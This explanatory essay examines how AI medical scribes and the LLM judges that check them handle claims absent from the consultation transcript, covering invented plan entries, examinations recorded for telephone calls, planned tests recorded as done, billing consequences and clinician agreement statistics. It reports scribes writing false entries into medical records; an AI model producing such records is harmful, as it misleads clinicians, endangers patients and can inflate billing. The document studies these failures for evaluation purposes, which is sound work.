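The note's Plan is to wait for the *H. pylori* result and "treat if positive using a non-penicillin regimen". The doctor ordered the test but never discussed treating the infection. Vachhani and colleagues accept the claim because amoxicillin, a penicillin, is standard therapy and the man's allergy "mandates" an alternative.

The main reason to accept the warning in the Plan is safety. It could stop a colleague who handles the test result from prescribing amoxicillin without checking the allergy list, which might otherwise happen. The doctor had also asked about allergies, and very few doctors would knowingly ignore the answer.

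American guidelines support the instruction more than the reason given for it. The American College of Gastroenterology's *ACG Clinical Guideline* on *H. pylori* recommends 14 days of bismuth quadruple therapy as the preferred first treatment, unless tests have shown which antibiotics will work. This therapy combines bismuth, an acid reducer and two antibiotics, neither of them a penicillin. So a doctor following the guideline would normally choose a non-penicillin regimen for this man even if he had no allergy. Amoxicillin is a more common first choice in some other countries.

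"Mandates" is also too strong. The college's summary, ACG (2025), advises doctors to consider referring patients with a penicillin allergy for formal testing or desensitisation. This man had a rash years ago, and many people with that kind of history turn out to tolerate penicillin. His doctor might have wanted him tested before ruling anything out.

The guidelines recommend treating the infection and taking the allergy into account, and the doctor very probably intended both. But the transcript doesn't show that the doctor had already ruled out penicillins. Writing "Penicillin allergy (rash): check before choosing antibiotics" would give a colleague the same warning without attributing that decision to the doctor.

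A helpful addition could become a dangerous false record. The same summary advises stopping PPIs, the type of acid reducer this doctor started, for two weeks before the test that confirms a cure, because they can cause a false negative. They can also cause one on a first breath test. The doctor didn't say when the man should take that test, but a scribe that completed plans from guidelines might add "patient to take breath test before starting PPI".

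That would be an excellent reminder to the doctor, but it would misstate what happened at the visit, because nobody told the man to wait. If he took the drug first and tested negative, a colleague who believed the note would have less reason to doubt the result.

### An HbA1c test

Vachhani and colleagues mention the HbA1c order only briefly, as a guideline-based entry for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes. The symptoms justify a blood test, and leaving it out of the Plan could delay a diagnosis.

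But HbA1c isn't the only suitable test. The doctor might have preferred to measure blood glucose directly, or might already have had a recent result. The doctor might also have forgotten. In that case the note hides the mistake by showing an order that the laboratory never received. A colleague reading the note would wait for a result instead of ordering the test.

The judge may have accepted the test, despite the rule against tests nobody mentioned, because of the order of steps in the Stage 2 prompt. When a claim has no direct support, the judge checks whether it is a reasonable inference or a standard summary. If so, the judge marks it as supported and stops, so a sensible test can pass before the judge reaches the prohibited inferences. Putting those first would be an easy change to try.

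### Referral if symptoms persist

The stomach-pain note recommends considering "gastroenterology referral and upper endoscopy if symptoms persist or alarm features develop". The doctor asked the man to come back in four weeks, or sooner if necessary, but didn't mention a specialist.

Vachhani and colleagues call the referral standard of care and name two bodies that publish guidelines, the American College of Gastroenterology and Britain's NICE. They don't cite a specific guideline, so readers can't check details such as how long the patient should first take the acid reducer or whether his age matters. The general recommendation is still easy to accept, because doctors ordinarily refer patients whose symptoms don't respond to treatment.

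A plan with a next step is more useful because whoever sees the man in four weeks would know what to do if he were no better. The word "consider" still leaves room for judgement.

Even so, the doctor may have had another next step in mind, such as a higher dose or another drug. If the man turned out to have stomach cancer and nobody had referred him, the invented entry would suggest that the doctor had planned for persistent symptoms and then failed to follow the plan. Or it might protect a doctor who had never thought about referral.

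Under its own rules, the judge should have flagged the endoscopy in this entry, because it is a procedure nobody mentioned. The published table of verdicts covers only the referral. It also leaves out "Monitor blood pressure", another sensible instruction in the Plan that the doctor never gave.

### Writing the step as a suggestion

Changing the wording can change which of the three statements a note makes, and therefore what evidence it needs:

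| Wording | Statement | Evidence needed | Verdict for the stomach-pain visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggestion for clinician, not discussed: referral if symptoms persist" | Recommended | A guideline | Acceptable if the guideline agrees |
| "Consider referral if symptoms persist", in the Plan | Intended, or possibly only recommended | The doctor's words or actions | Unsupported as the doctor's plan |
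| "Will refer if symptoms persist" | Intended | The doctor's words or actions | Unsupported |
| "Discussed referral with patient" | Done | The conversation | False |

"Consider" is ambiguous because doctors use it in their own plans as a note to themselves. A reader will assume the doctor wrote the sentence, or at least thought it. Moving it out of the Plan and labelling it as the software's suggestion removes the ambiguity.

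That solution can bring a scribe under medical device rules. Fox and colleagues explain that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician didn't state. Britain's rules depend on whether the maker intends the product to suggest treatment. A maker that labels its scribe's suggestions is therefore more likely to face device rules in Britain than one whose scribe occasionally adds them to the Plan unlabelled, although the labelled version is safer for the reader. The Australian rule is better in this respect because it depends on what the software generates, whether or not the recommendation is labelled.

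### "Alert, in no acute distress"

The note's examination opens with "Alert, in no acute distress", a stock phrase for a patient who is awake and doesn't look seriously ill. The doctor said nothing like it. Under the Stage 2 prompt, the judge may accept "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, and Vachhani and colleagues describe this man's as normal.

Neither the transcript nor the note contains any vital signs, such as pulse, temperature or blood pressure. The patient takes medication for hypertension, so it isn't safe to assume that all of them were normal. Unless the judge had other information, it accepted the phrase on a condition it couldn't check.

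Including the phrase is still reasonable, because it is likely to be true and the doctor can delete it if it isn't. The man answered the doctor's questions coherently, which shows that he was alert. A doctor in the same room would probably have remarked on serious distress or acted on it.

The trouble is that readers treat it as an observation. When a doctor chooses to write that a patient was in no distress, the words are evidence of how the patient looked. How strong that evidence is depends on the ratio

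P(phrase | patient looked well) / P(phrase | patient looked ill)

If a scribe adds the phrase whenever nobody mentions distress, some notes will include it for patients who looked ill but whose doctor didn't say so. The ratio then moves towards 1, and at 1 a reader learns nothing from the phrase. The reader can't tell from the note that the phrase was added this way. If the man had collapsed with a bleeding ulcer that evening, investigators would have read it as the doctor's account of him that morning.

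Doctors' own notes are imperfect too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each. Some doctors surely write "no acute distress" out of habit, but they have at least seen the patient, which a scribe working from audio has not.

### Spelling out a normal heart examination

Some stock phrases only expand on what the doctor said. Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's heart and says "heart sounds clear", and the note records "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". A murmur is the sound of turbulent blood flow, a gallop is an extra heart sound, and a rub is a scratching noise from inflamed lining around the heart.

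If the doctor meant that all the sounds were normal, each of the three denials follows. The patient's denial of any blood in his stool or vomit similarly supported several narrower medical terms. Spelling out the denials also helps a reader who wants to know whether a murmur was absent at an earlier visit.

A cautious reviewer could object that "clear" may describe a brief listen, while the three denials suggest that the doctor listened carefully for each sound. Gallops in particular can be faint. Most clinicians would probably accept the expansion in a routine visit, but when the visit is about a suspected heart problem, the writer of the note should keep the doctor's words or ask for confirmation.

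Adding "lungs clear" would be different, because nothing in the transcript shows that the doctor listened to the lungs. A scribe can spell out the result of an examination that the transcript shows took place, as long as it stays within what the doctor checked. It shouldn't add a second examination just because doctors usually perform the two together.

### Examinations over the telephone

The danger is most obvious when an examination was impossible. In the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, two of the three scribes included examination findings in their notes on telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, but the note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

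The audit contains 42 verified findings of this kind, from ten consultations, but they represent only about 13 distinct errors because several of its error searches could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues also had no reliable label for which other consultations were remote, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often scribes invent an examination during a phone call.

In these notes, the scribe had rewritten the patient's history as examination findings. The patient may have accurately described a real rash, but the scribe was wrong to present it as something the clinician had seen. A later doctor might then rule out a diagnosis, believing that a colleague had inspected the skin.

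Neither judging rule reliably catches a patient's report that is recorded as an examination finding. Suppose a patient on the phone reports a red rash, and the note puts "red rash" under the examination. A literal judge that checks only those two words will find them in the transcript. The inference-aware judge may be even more likely to pass the claim, because it is prompted to accept support from any section of the note. The judge needs the claim to include its source, as in "the clinician saw a red rash", so that it can reject the claim even though the patient reported the rash.

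The same audit found other records of things that hadn't happened:

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An electrocardiogram that the patient still had to book appears as performed that day |
| Advice never given, or symptoms never asked about | 20 | 8 | The clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained aspirin's risks, and the note records the advice as given at this visit |
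| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |
| Unmeasured or corrupted values recorded as vital signs | 13 | 4 | A temperature the patient took at home appears as a clinic measurement, and as 13.7°C |
| A withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and the note records the splint as applied |

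These counts also include repeats. Fox and colleagues graded 44 of the 46 findings about planned tests and unchosen options as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. For example, someone who believes an electrocardiogram has already been done may not arrange one.

The splint is a good test of literal checking because the clinician did say its name, "thumb spica", so a judge that looks only for a matching phrase will find one. The judge also has to follow the conversation to the correction and check whether anyone actually applied anything. Being strict about wording doesn't help much unless the judge is equally strict about who did what.

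### What a signature can and can't make true

There is a good argument for letting scribe software propose Plan entries that nobody mentioned, because the note is only a draft. If the doctor reads "refer if symptoms persist", agrees and signs, the referral becomes the doctor's plan, whatever the transcript contains. The argument works only when the doctor notices the entry, and it doesn't extend to events such as examinations, because signing the note can't make them have happened.

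American doctors have a strong legal reason to notice when a note includes care steps or examination findings nobody mentioned. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that legal commentators treat an electronic signature as attesting that the physician has reviewed the note and vouches for it. In nearly every scenario, the physician is liable, not the scribe's vendor. But one hospital leader Shryock interviewed doubted that anyone would read a fiftieth note with full attention after 49 perfect ones.

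So far, claims about the malpractice risk of AI scribes rest mostly on expert opinion about what courts would do. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reported in September that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. One physician, who is also a lawyer, warned that cases may exist that aren't public.

The billing rules are more definite. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays more for complex visits. The record must support the codes on the claim, according to *Evaluation & Management Services*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. For most visits, the billing level depends on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent. The history and examination no longer affect it. An invented "no acute distress" therefore usually won't raise the bill, but it is still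 a false entry in the record.

An invented test order can raise the level at which a visit is coded. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2021) explains that tests ordered during a visit count towards the complexity of the doctor's decisions. Under the 2021 coding rules, two different tests count as a limited amount of data and three as a moderate amount. If a doctor ordered two tests and a scribe added an HbA1c, the amount of data would rise from limited to moderate. The patient's problems and the risks of treatment also count, so the extra test wouldn't always change the final level.

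Under guidance from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a test can count toward the bill even if the doctor and patient considered it together and didn't choose it. A scribe that invents such a discussion could therefore affect the bill without inventing an order.

CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), a Medicare booklet for clinicians, allows the reason for ordering a test to go unwritten if a reader can easily infer it. The man's breath test meets that standard because the doctor was clearly looking for a cause of ulcers. But the booklet also requires the billing claim to show the services correctly, so it doesn't justify inferring that a doctor ordered a test.

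Incomplete notes are also a problem. In its 2024 data, CMS projects $3.9 billion in improper payments for these visits and attributes 34.1% of improper payments to insufficient documentation. A scribe can help by recording what the doctor said and did, but if it fills gaps with likely care, it makes the documentation look sufficient when it isn't.

Medicare providers may bill only for services they provided, as the Department of Justice stated when it announced a settlement over medically unnecessary braces. In another case, the department objected to a doctor's claims for visits at which staff had only passed on test results, sometimes from a telephone script. Neither case involved an AI scribe.

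The False Claims Act, the main federal law against such billing, imposes triple damages plus penalties on anyone who knowingly makes a false claim, according to the Department of Justice. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes. A doctor who overlooks one invented test is in a much better position than a clinic that knows its scribe invents tests and keeps billing for them.

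Software settings can also create liability. Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025) describes a $45 million settlement, which the department announced in late 2025, over allegations that a provider had manipulated its electronic record system to bill the highest-paying code. A clinic that configured its scribe to add billable care steps would raise similar questions.

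### Do scribes raise bills?

Revenue seems to rise at some organisations that use scribes. In *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, Bruce (2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. Advisory Board (2026) cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco that found a gain of roughly $3,000 a year per physician.

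Extra revenue doesn't show that the notes contain invented care. According to Advisory Board, scribes may document complex work that doctors used to leave out, suggest additional codes, or free up time for doctors to see more patients. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a research leader at the data company Trilliant Health similarly suggests that doctors had previously billed for less work than they did.

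Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift towards higher-level visit codes at six large health systems that had adopted scribes. The comparison runs from 2018 to 2024, which includes the January 2021 change in office-visit rules, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with scribes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives other reasons: older and sicker patients, and simpler care moving elsewhere.

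None of these figures separates accurate additions from false ones. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that few independent studies have checked these tools' accuracy, and that errors could lead to underpayment as well as overpayment. To find out how much of the extra revenue comes from invented care, auditors would have to compare billed orders and services with recordings of the visits, but some scribes don't keep the recording or transcript.

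## Graded verdicts, and how far clinicians agree on them

A literal judge gives the same verdict to "emesis" for vomiting, an unconfirmed ulcer, and a physical examination invented for a telephone call. To tell such claims apart, developers have given the judge more verdicts to choose from, asked it a different question, or given it a second document to compare. Most of these methods rely on what a clinician would infer or understand, so they work only if clinicians largely agree about that.

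### Five levels of support

Abridge published its internal guidelines in August 2025. They give each claim one of five levels, according to how well the transcript supports it:

- Directly supported: the claim matches the transcript with no meaningful deviation or assumption.
- Reasonable inference: nobody said it, but other interpretations are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently infer it from the transcript alone.
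- Questionable inference: the claim is plausible, but so are other interpretations, and most clinicians wouldn't feel confident inferring it.
- Unmentioned: most clinicians would agree that nothing in the transcript points to it.
- Contradiction: the claim directly conflicts with the transcript.

These levels resemble the five tiers in the 100-note experiment, except that Abridge divides inferences into strong and weak ones.

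A separate scale rates the severity of unsupported claims as major, moderate or minimal, depending on what would probably happen if nobody corrected them. Any inaccurate claim that could plausibly affect care is at least moderate. Abridge also treats an error as worse if it is hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong dose. Because the two scales are separate, a reviewer can record that a claim is pure invention but harmless, or a fair guess but dangerous if wrong.

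In Abridge's product, one model rates the claims in a draft and explains its ratings. A second system then corrects each flagged claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In one example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it. The option to dismiss a flag is a useful safeguard that AgenticSum's loop lacks, since it rewrites every sentence the judge rejects.

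Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Without a false-alarm rate, the 97% is hard to interpret.

Four of the five definitions depend on a reader's judgement, and three of them mention "most clinicians". Read literally, they make each rating a prediction about a survey. If seven out of ten clinicians surveyed about the patient on metformin said they would confidently infer diabetes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all clinicians who would agree would run from about 40% to 89%, so even ten opinions wouldn't show whether the inference was reasonable or questionable.

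### Evidence against a claim and no evidence at all

VeriFact, the Stanford system that checks summaries against hospital records, has a simpler scale. It marks a claim Not Supported if the record counts against it, and Not Addressed if the record has no information on it. A reviewer fixing the text can correct a Not Supported claim from the record, but has to look elsewhere to settle one marked Not Addressed.

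For example, "54-year-old" in the stomach-pain note would be Not Addressed if the judge had only the transcript, since the patient's chart might confirm it. A literal judge would label it a hallucination.

The boundary between Not Supported and Not Addressed is less clear in practice. In Chung and colleagues' printed example, the judge marked a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) as Not Supported and vomiting as Not Addressed, in both cases because the record didn't mention them. Perhaps the labels differed because a record with so much cardiac history would be likely to mention cardiomyopathy if the man had it. That would be sensible, but a reader who saw only the labels would think that the record contradicted one claim and not the other.

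A three-verdict scale also doesn't specify how much inference to allow. If the source mentions burning pain and a breath test, the judge still has to decide whether the claim of an ulcer is Supported.

### Whether a clinician would be misled

In production, Fox and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether a clinician would "form a meaningfully different understanding of the patient" from the note than the transcript supports. The judge answers yes or no for the whole note, and one bad item is enough for a yes.

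The prompt lists fabricated content, material misrepresentation, and conclusions that go too far as items to flag. In an invented example of fabrication, the doctor mentions only "the new medication" but the note records amitriptyline 50 mg nightly. In an example of misrepresentation, the note says a patient has lost five pounds when their weight is stable. The stable angina case illustrates a conclusion that goes too far. The judge should answer no unless it can point to a specific item that the transcript doesn't support.

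This question combines two things that Abridge rates separately, so an unsupported claim passes if it wouldn't change anyone's understanding of the patient. That suits a clinic deciding which notes to reread. It is less useful to a developer, who would also want to know about harmless inventions because the same fault might later produce a harmful one.

In Fox and colleagues' planted-error tests, this judge was good at detecting added or altered content, scoring 0.886, where 0.5 is chance. But it also flagged clean notes in 27 of 224 judgements (about one in eight).

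### Starting from a clinician's own note

Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, use two references instead of one. Their method breaks each generated note into small facts and checks them in two steps:

1. It compares the facts with a note that a clinician wrote for the same visit. This identifies omissions, contradictions and additions.
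2. It checks each addition against the transcript, to separate valid elaborations from unsupported content.

Across eight note-writing models, the transcript supported 92% of the additions. A judge that had only the clinician's note would have wrongly rejected nearly all of them. Clinicians leave out much of what patients say, so a fact's absence from their notes is weak evidence that the scribe invented it.

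The first step could also help with diagnoses nobody named. If the doctor in the stomach-pain case had written "possible peptic ulcer" in their own note, a scribe's "possible peptic ulcer" would match it. The judge would then have direct evidence of what the doctor was thinking, which a transcript often can't provide.

However, a fact that matches the clinician's note never reaches the second step, so the method accepts any mistake the clinician and the scribe share. Such mistakes may not be rare. Fox and colleagues found averages of 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies per note in two public collections of clinician-written notes, though models did the auditing and applied a strict standard. The method also needs a clinician to write a full note, which is the work a scribe is supposed to save, so it is practical for testing a scribe before a hospital buys it but not for checking every visit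 afterwards.

### Six claims under four rules

The table applies the literal rule and three of the other methods to claims from earlier cases. It leaves out Latif and colleagues' method, which would need a clinician's own note for each case. "Published" marks verdicts printed by a method's developers or, under the literal rule, by Vachhani and colleagues. The unmarked verdicts come from applying each method's written definitions, and another reader might apply some of them differently.

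| Claim, and what the source contains | Literal rule | Five levels | Three verdicts | Different understanding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nausea without emesis"; the patient had nausea but no vomiting | Flag (published) | Directly supported | Supported | No flag | Only the wording differs |
| "No murmurs, gallops, or rubs"; the doctor said "heart sounds clear" | Flag | Reasonable inference | Supported | No flag (published) | The note spells out what "clear" normally covers |
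| Diabetes; the doctor continued metformin and monitored HbA1c | Flag | Reasonable inference (published) | Not Addressed | No flag | Diabetes is probable, but nobody named it |
| Peptic ulcer disease, stated as fact; the doctor was testing for a cause of ulcers | Flag (published) | Questionable inference | Not Addressed | Flag | Other causes of the pain were still plausible |
| "15 pack-year history"; the patient smoked for about fifteen years | Flag | Questionable inference | Not Addressed | Flag | He never said how much he smoked |
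| Intubated because of septic shock; the nursing notes give a procedure as the reason | Flag | Contradiction | Not Supported (published) | Flag | The record gives a different reason |

The literal rule flags all six claims, and the "different understanding" question flags three. For the other two methods, the number depends on which verdicts count as hallucinations. The five-level method flags one claim if only unmentioned claims and contradictions count, three if questionable inferences also count, and five if reasonable inferences count as well. The three-verdict method flags one or four.

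So a graded scale still requires a cut-off. Its advantage is that the judge's verdicts don't depend on the cut-off. A hospital that distrusts all inferences and one that accepts strong ones could calculate different rates from the same verdicts.

The diabetes verdicts are the most open to dispute. Abridge's definition requires other interpretations to be highly unlikely, and a clinician who often prescribes metformin for prediabetes might not consider that interpretation unlikely. If the patient had prediabetes, the note would also give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding.

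More levels don't necessarily make a judge agree more with experts. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had radiologists and six judge models rate summaries of patient records. They tried scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points and found no clear link between the number of points and how closely the models agreed with the radiologists. One judge rated the completeness of the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, and listed the same faults every time. Abridge's levels have verbal definitions, which may help, but a judge could still apply them inconsistently.

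### How often three clinicians agree

VeriFact's dataset is the largest source of evidence on whether clinicians could supply a standard. A group of 25 clinicians judged its 13,290 statements, with three judging each one. The table shows how often they agreed on claims and on whole sentences from summaries written by a model or a doctor.

| Statements compared | Model's text, claims | Model's text, sentences | Doctor's text, claims | Doctor's text, sentences |
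|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| At least one clinician chose Not Supported | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| At least one clinician chose Not Addressed | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

Much of the fall from 88.5% to 34.0% comes from how the claims were selected. Keeping only the claims that at least one clinician rejected removes every claim that all three accepted, and those accounted for most of the agreement.

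If the percentages are shares of agreeing pairs among the three clinicians, a claim scores 100% when all three choose the same verdict, 33% when one dissents, and 0% when all three differ. The average for a group of disputed claims will therefore be near 33% unless many of them are unanimous rejections. This group averaged 34.0%, so all three clinicians chose Not Supported for few of its claims, and for only 1% if no claim received three different verdicts.

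Even good reviewers can produce numbers like these. In a simplified example, three clinicians accept or reject each of 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported. Each clinician has a 95% chance of judging any claim correctly, independently of the others. Any two of them would agree on 90.5% of all the claims, but on only 49% of the claims that at least one of the three rejects. If only 10 claims are unsupported, the second figure falls to 37%.

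So agreement of around a third shows that one clinician's rejection may be weak evidence, but not that the clinicians were guessing. In the example with 10 unsupported claims, each clinician rejects about 59 claims and is right about fewer than 10 of them.

### What correcting for chance adds

Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Chance-corrected measures try to allow for this. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, the usual form is

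coefficient = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Measures differ in how they calculate E, the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each reject a share r of the claims, Cohen's kappa uses E = r² + (1 − r)², while Gwet's AC1, which Chung and colleagues report, uses E = 2r(1 − r).

The choice between AC1 and kappa makes a large difference when rejections are rare. Suppose two clinicians judge 100 claims. Both accept 90 of them, and each rejects five that the other accepts. They agree on 90% of the claims but never on a rejection. AC1 is 0.89, which looks excellent, but kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which describes a system for summarising mental health records, reports both measures and finds that they no longer diverge when about a third of the items contain an error.

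VeriFact's clinicians had an overall AC1 of 0.88 on claims from model-written text. As the example shows, AC1 can be this high even when clinicians almost never agree about which claims to reject. In the two disputed groups, AC1 was 0.09 and 0.03, close to chance.

Those low scores call for the same caution as the percentages, because correcting for chance doesn't correct for how the claims were selected. When 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the imaginary clinicians who are right 95% of the time have an AC1 of 0.89 across all the claims, but −0.02 on the claims that at least one of them rejects.

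It would be more useful to know how often a second clinician rejects a claim that the first rejected. Chung's team has released the individual labels as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so researchers with access can calculate this.

### Missed passages and different standards

Clinicians can disagree because one overlooked something, or because they have different standards for what counts as support. The VeriFact data suggest that clinicians often overlooked things. The model wrote its summaries using only the notes in the dataset, so few of its claims should have been missing from them. When one clinician chose Not Addressed, the other two had often found a relevant passage.

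Doctors' summaries were different. Their authors had also talked to the patient and read notes from other parts of the hospital, so the dataset really did lack some of what they wrote. As one would expect, clinicians agreed more often about Not Addressed for these summaries, at 45.7% for claims and 50.7% for sentences. (The model's text had given 31.1% and 30.8%.)

A consultation transcript is much shorter than a hospital record, so reviewers should overlook less. VeriFact's figures may therefore understate how well clinicians would agree about a visit note. But visit notes contain many inferences about what the doctor was thinking, which could cause more disagreement about standards.

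Oversight also complicates the comparison between VeriFact's judge and the clinicians. In the January 2025 preprint, the judge matched the clinicians' final verdicts up to 92.7% of the time, and Chung and colleagues suggest that it checks facts better than the average clinician. *NEJM AI* published the study that December. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, which is now an old model.

But the 88.5% measures clinicians against one another, whereas the 92.7% measures the judge against a majority verdict with disputes resolved. These aren't the same test. If each clinician gives the correct verdict with probability a, and their errors are independent, two of them will agree with probability

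a² + (1 − a)²

when there are two possible verdicts. Setting this equal to 0.885 gives a value for a of about 0.94. On those assumptions, the average clinician would match the correct verdicts 94% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did. The two are probably close, and the result doesn't show that the judge is better.

### Ten clinicians and one judge's flags

For ambient scribes, a more direct test is whether clinicians agree that a judge's flags are genuine. Fox and colleagues describe a study of this by Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* Ten outside clinicians reviewed an automated judge's flags, and their AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.24. If each gave a yes-or-no answer, two clinicians agreed on at most 62% of the flags, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

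This result is harder to attribute to claim selection than VeriFact's. The judge, not the clinicians, selected the claims, so the selection did not force the clinicians' agreement down to a third. The flagged claims were still probably harder than average, since the judge rarely flags claims that are obviously supported.

The judge disagreed with the clinicians about as much as they disagreed with one another. That isn't strong evidence for the judge, because even a mediocre judge can fall within the clinicians' range when they disagree this much. The researchers work for a scribe vendor, but they registered their plan in advance and kept the reviewers blinded.

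Suki, another scribe vendor, reports the same difficulty in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*. Reviewers scored 84 pairs of notes using a common quality questionnaire and couldn't agree on what counted as a hallucination. The questionnaire has reviewers rate the whole note on nine broad qualities instead of checking each claim, so the disagreement may be due more to the questionnaire than to the clinicians.

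Doctors agree more when the question is purely medical. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) asked ten physicians whether models had answered clinical questions correctly. Their average kappa was 0.612, which is usually considered moderate to substantial agreement. That figure can't be compared directly with an AC1 of 0.24, but the contrast is plausible, because two doctors can agree on how to treat an ulcer and still disagree about whether a note may mention one.

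Clinicians may also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study by a team at one scribe vendor, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have flagged errors that weren't there, the clinicians may have missed real ones, or both. Treating 6.2% as the true rate would assume that the clinicians missed nothing.

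A judge can still be useful when its error counts are unreliable. In *CliniCIRCA*, a judge flagged errors in 18 summaries, and a human annotator dismissed every flag in five of them. The judge flagged an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator upheld, and in one case it flagged 100 when the annotator upheld five. But the judge and the annotator ranked the summaries in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.77. A clinic could sensibly use such a judge to decide which summaries to check first, without relying on its error rate.

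### Is the literal rule more reproducible?

Defenders of the literal criterion can cite this disagreement. If clinicians can't agree on which inferences are reasonable, they give a judge no fixed standard to follow. The literal rule may be crude, but different reviewers should reach the same answer with it, because they only have to check the transcript for whether somebody said something.

Requiring an explicit statement in the source is right for some claims. If a note says "omeprazole 20 mg", two reviewers can search the transcript for the dose and agree in seconds on whether it was stated. The same is true of most names, dates and test results. A guess is also rarely acceptable for these claims, so a strict rule does little harm.

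The argument is weaker for the disputed claims. Clinicians in the VeriFact study only had to decide whether a record supported a statement, which is closer to checking what the record literally says than to judging what a good doctor would infer. They still disagreed about most rejections. People applying a strict rule still have to decide what counts as the same statement, as the split over "veneman" among Rashkin and colleagues' raters showed.

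Models aren't perfectly consistent either. Fox and colleagues ran eight judge designs three times each on the same notes. Half of the designs asked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note. Overall, the judges gave the same note the same verdict 93.2% of the time, which is good consistency.

Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect. In one audit of commercial scribes, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the wording of the review instruction. Two hospitals could both say they use a strict rule and get very different rates, unless they also use the same prompt and model.

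The flag rate can also stay the same while individual verdicts change. Fox and colleagues tried three versions of their production prompt that differed only in how they treated omissions. Each version flagged 27 of the 224 judgements on clean notes, but they didn't all flag the same notes.

The literal rule would be wrong even if the judge applied it with perfect consistency. For example, the judge would wrongly reject "emesis" every time. Most of the literal judge's flags in the 100-note experiment were false by the annotators' standard. Averaging repeated runs would reduce random variation, but most of those false flags would recur.

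Better definitions can also improve agreement. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of missing or mistaken details without a written rubric, the models' kappa was 0.177. With a rubric it was 0.662, although the second comparison used a different pair of models and more items, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Two clinicians later used the same rubric to grade separate samples of errors. Of their 32 grades, 25 matched the existing ones exactly and the other seven were one grade away.

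Severity and support are different judgments, so this doesn't prove that a rubric would help clinicians agree about inferences. A direct test would have several clinicians judge the same claims under both a literal rule and a detailed inference rule. Researchers could compare how often a second clinician agreed with the first one's rejection under each rule. If the literal rule produced more agreement only on doses, names and dates, that would be a reason to use it only for those claims.

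Some disagreement would probably remain under any rule, and a judge could report it instead of forcing a verdict. The clinician who saw the patient can often settle a disputed claim at once, because they know whether they suspected an ulcer or why they prescribed metformin. Current judges seem unlikely to ask the clinician unless prompted to. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine judge models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and the two strongest never did.

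## What a literal score measures

A buyer comparing scribes will probably see only one percentage for each product, not the verdicts behind it. Choosing the scribe with the lowest percentage makes sense only if it invents less than the others, which may not be true with a literal judge, even one that applies its rule perfectly.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two properties of a judge determine how far its measured rate is from the true one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. A claim counts as supported here if qualified readers accept it. Then

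measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The measured fabrication rate includes both the fabrications that the judge catches and the good claims that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 5% of claims are fabrications, and that the judge catches 90% of fabrications (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of good claims (its specificity). It correctly flags 4.5% of all claims and wrongly flags 9.5%, so the measured rate is 14%. Perfect sensitivity would raise that rate by only half a point, while perfect specificity would lower it by 9.5 points. When fabrications are rare, the measured rate depends mostly on how often the judge wrongly flags good claims.

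A judge with poor specificity can still rank writers correctly. The same formula can be written as

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every writer and add up to more than 1, a writer who fabricates more always gets a higher score. Someone who knew both values could calculate the true fabrication rate from the score.

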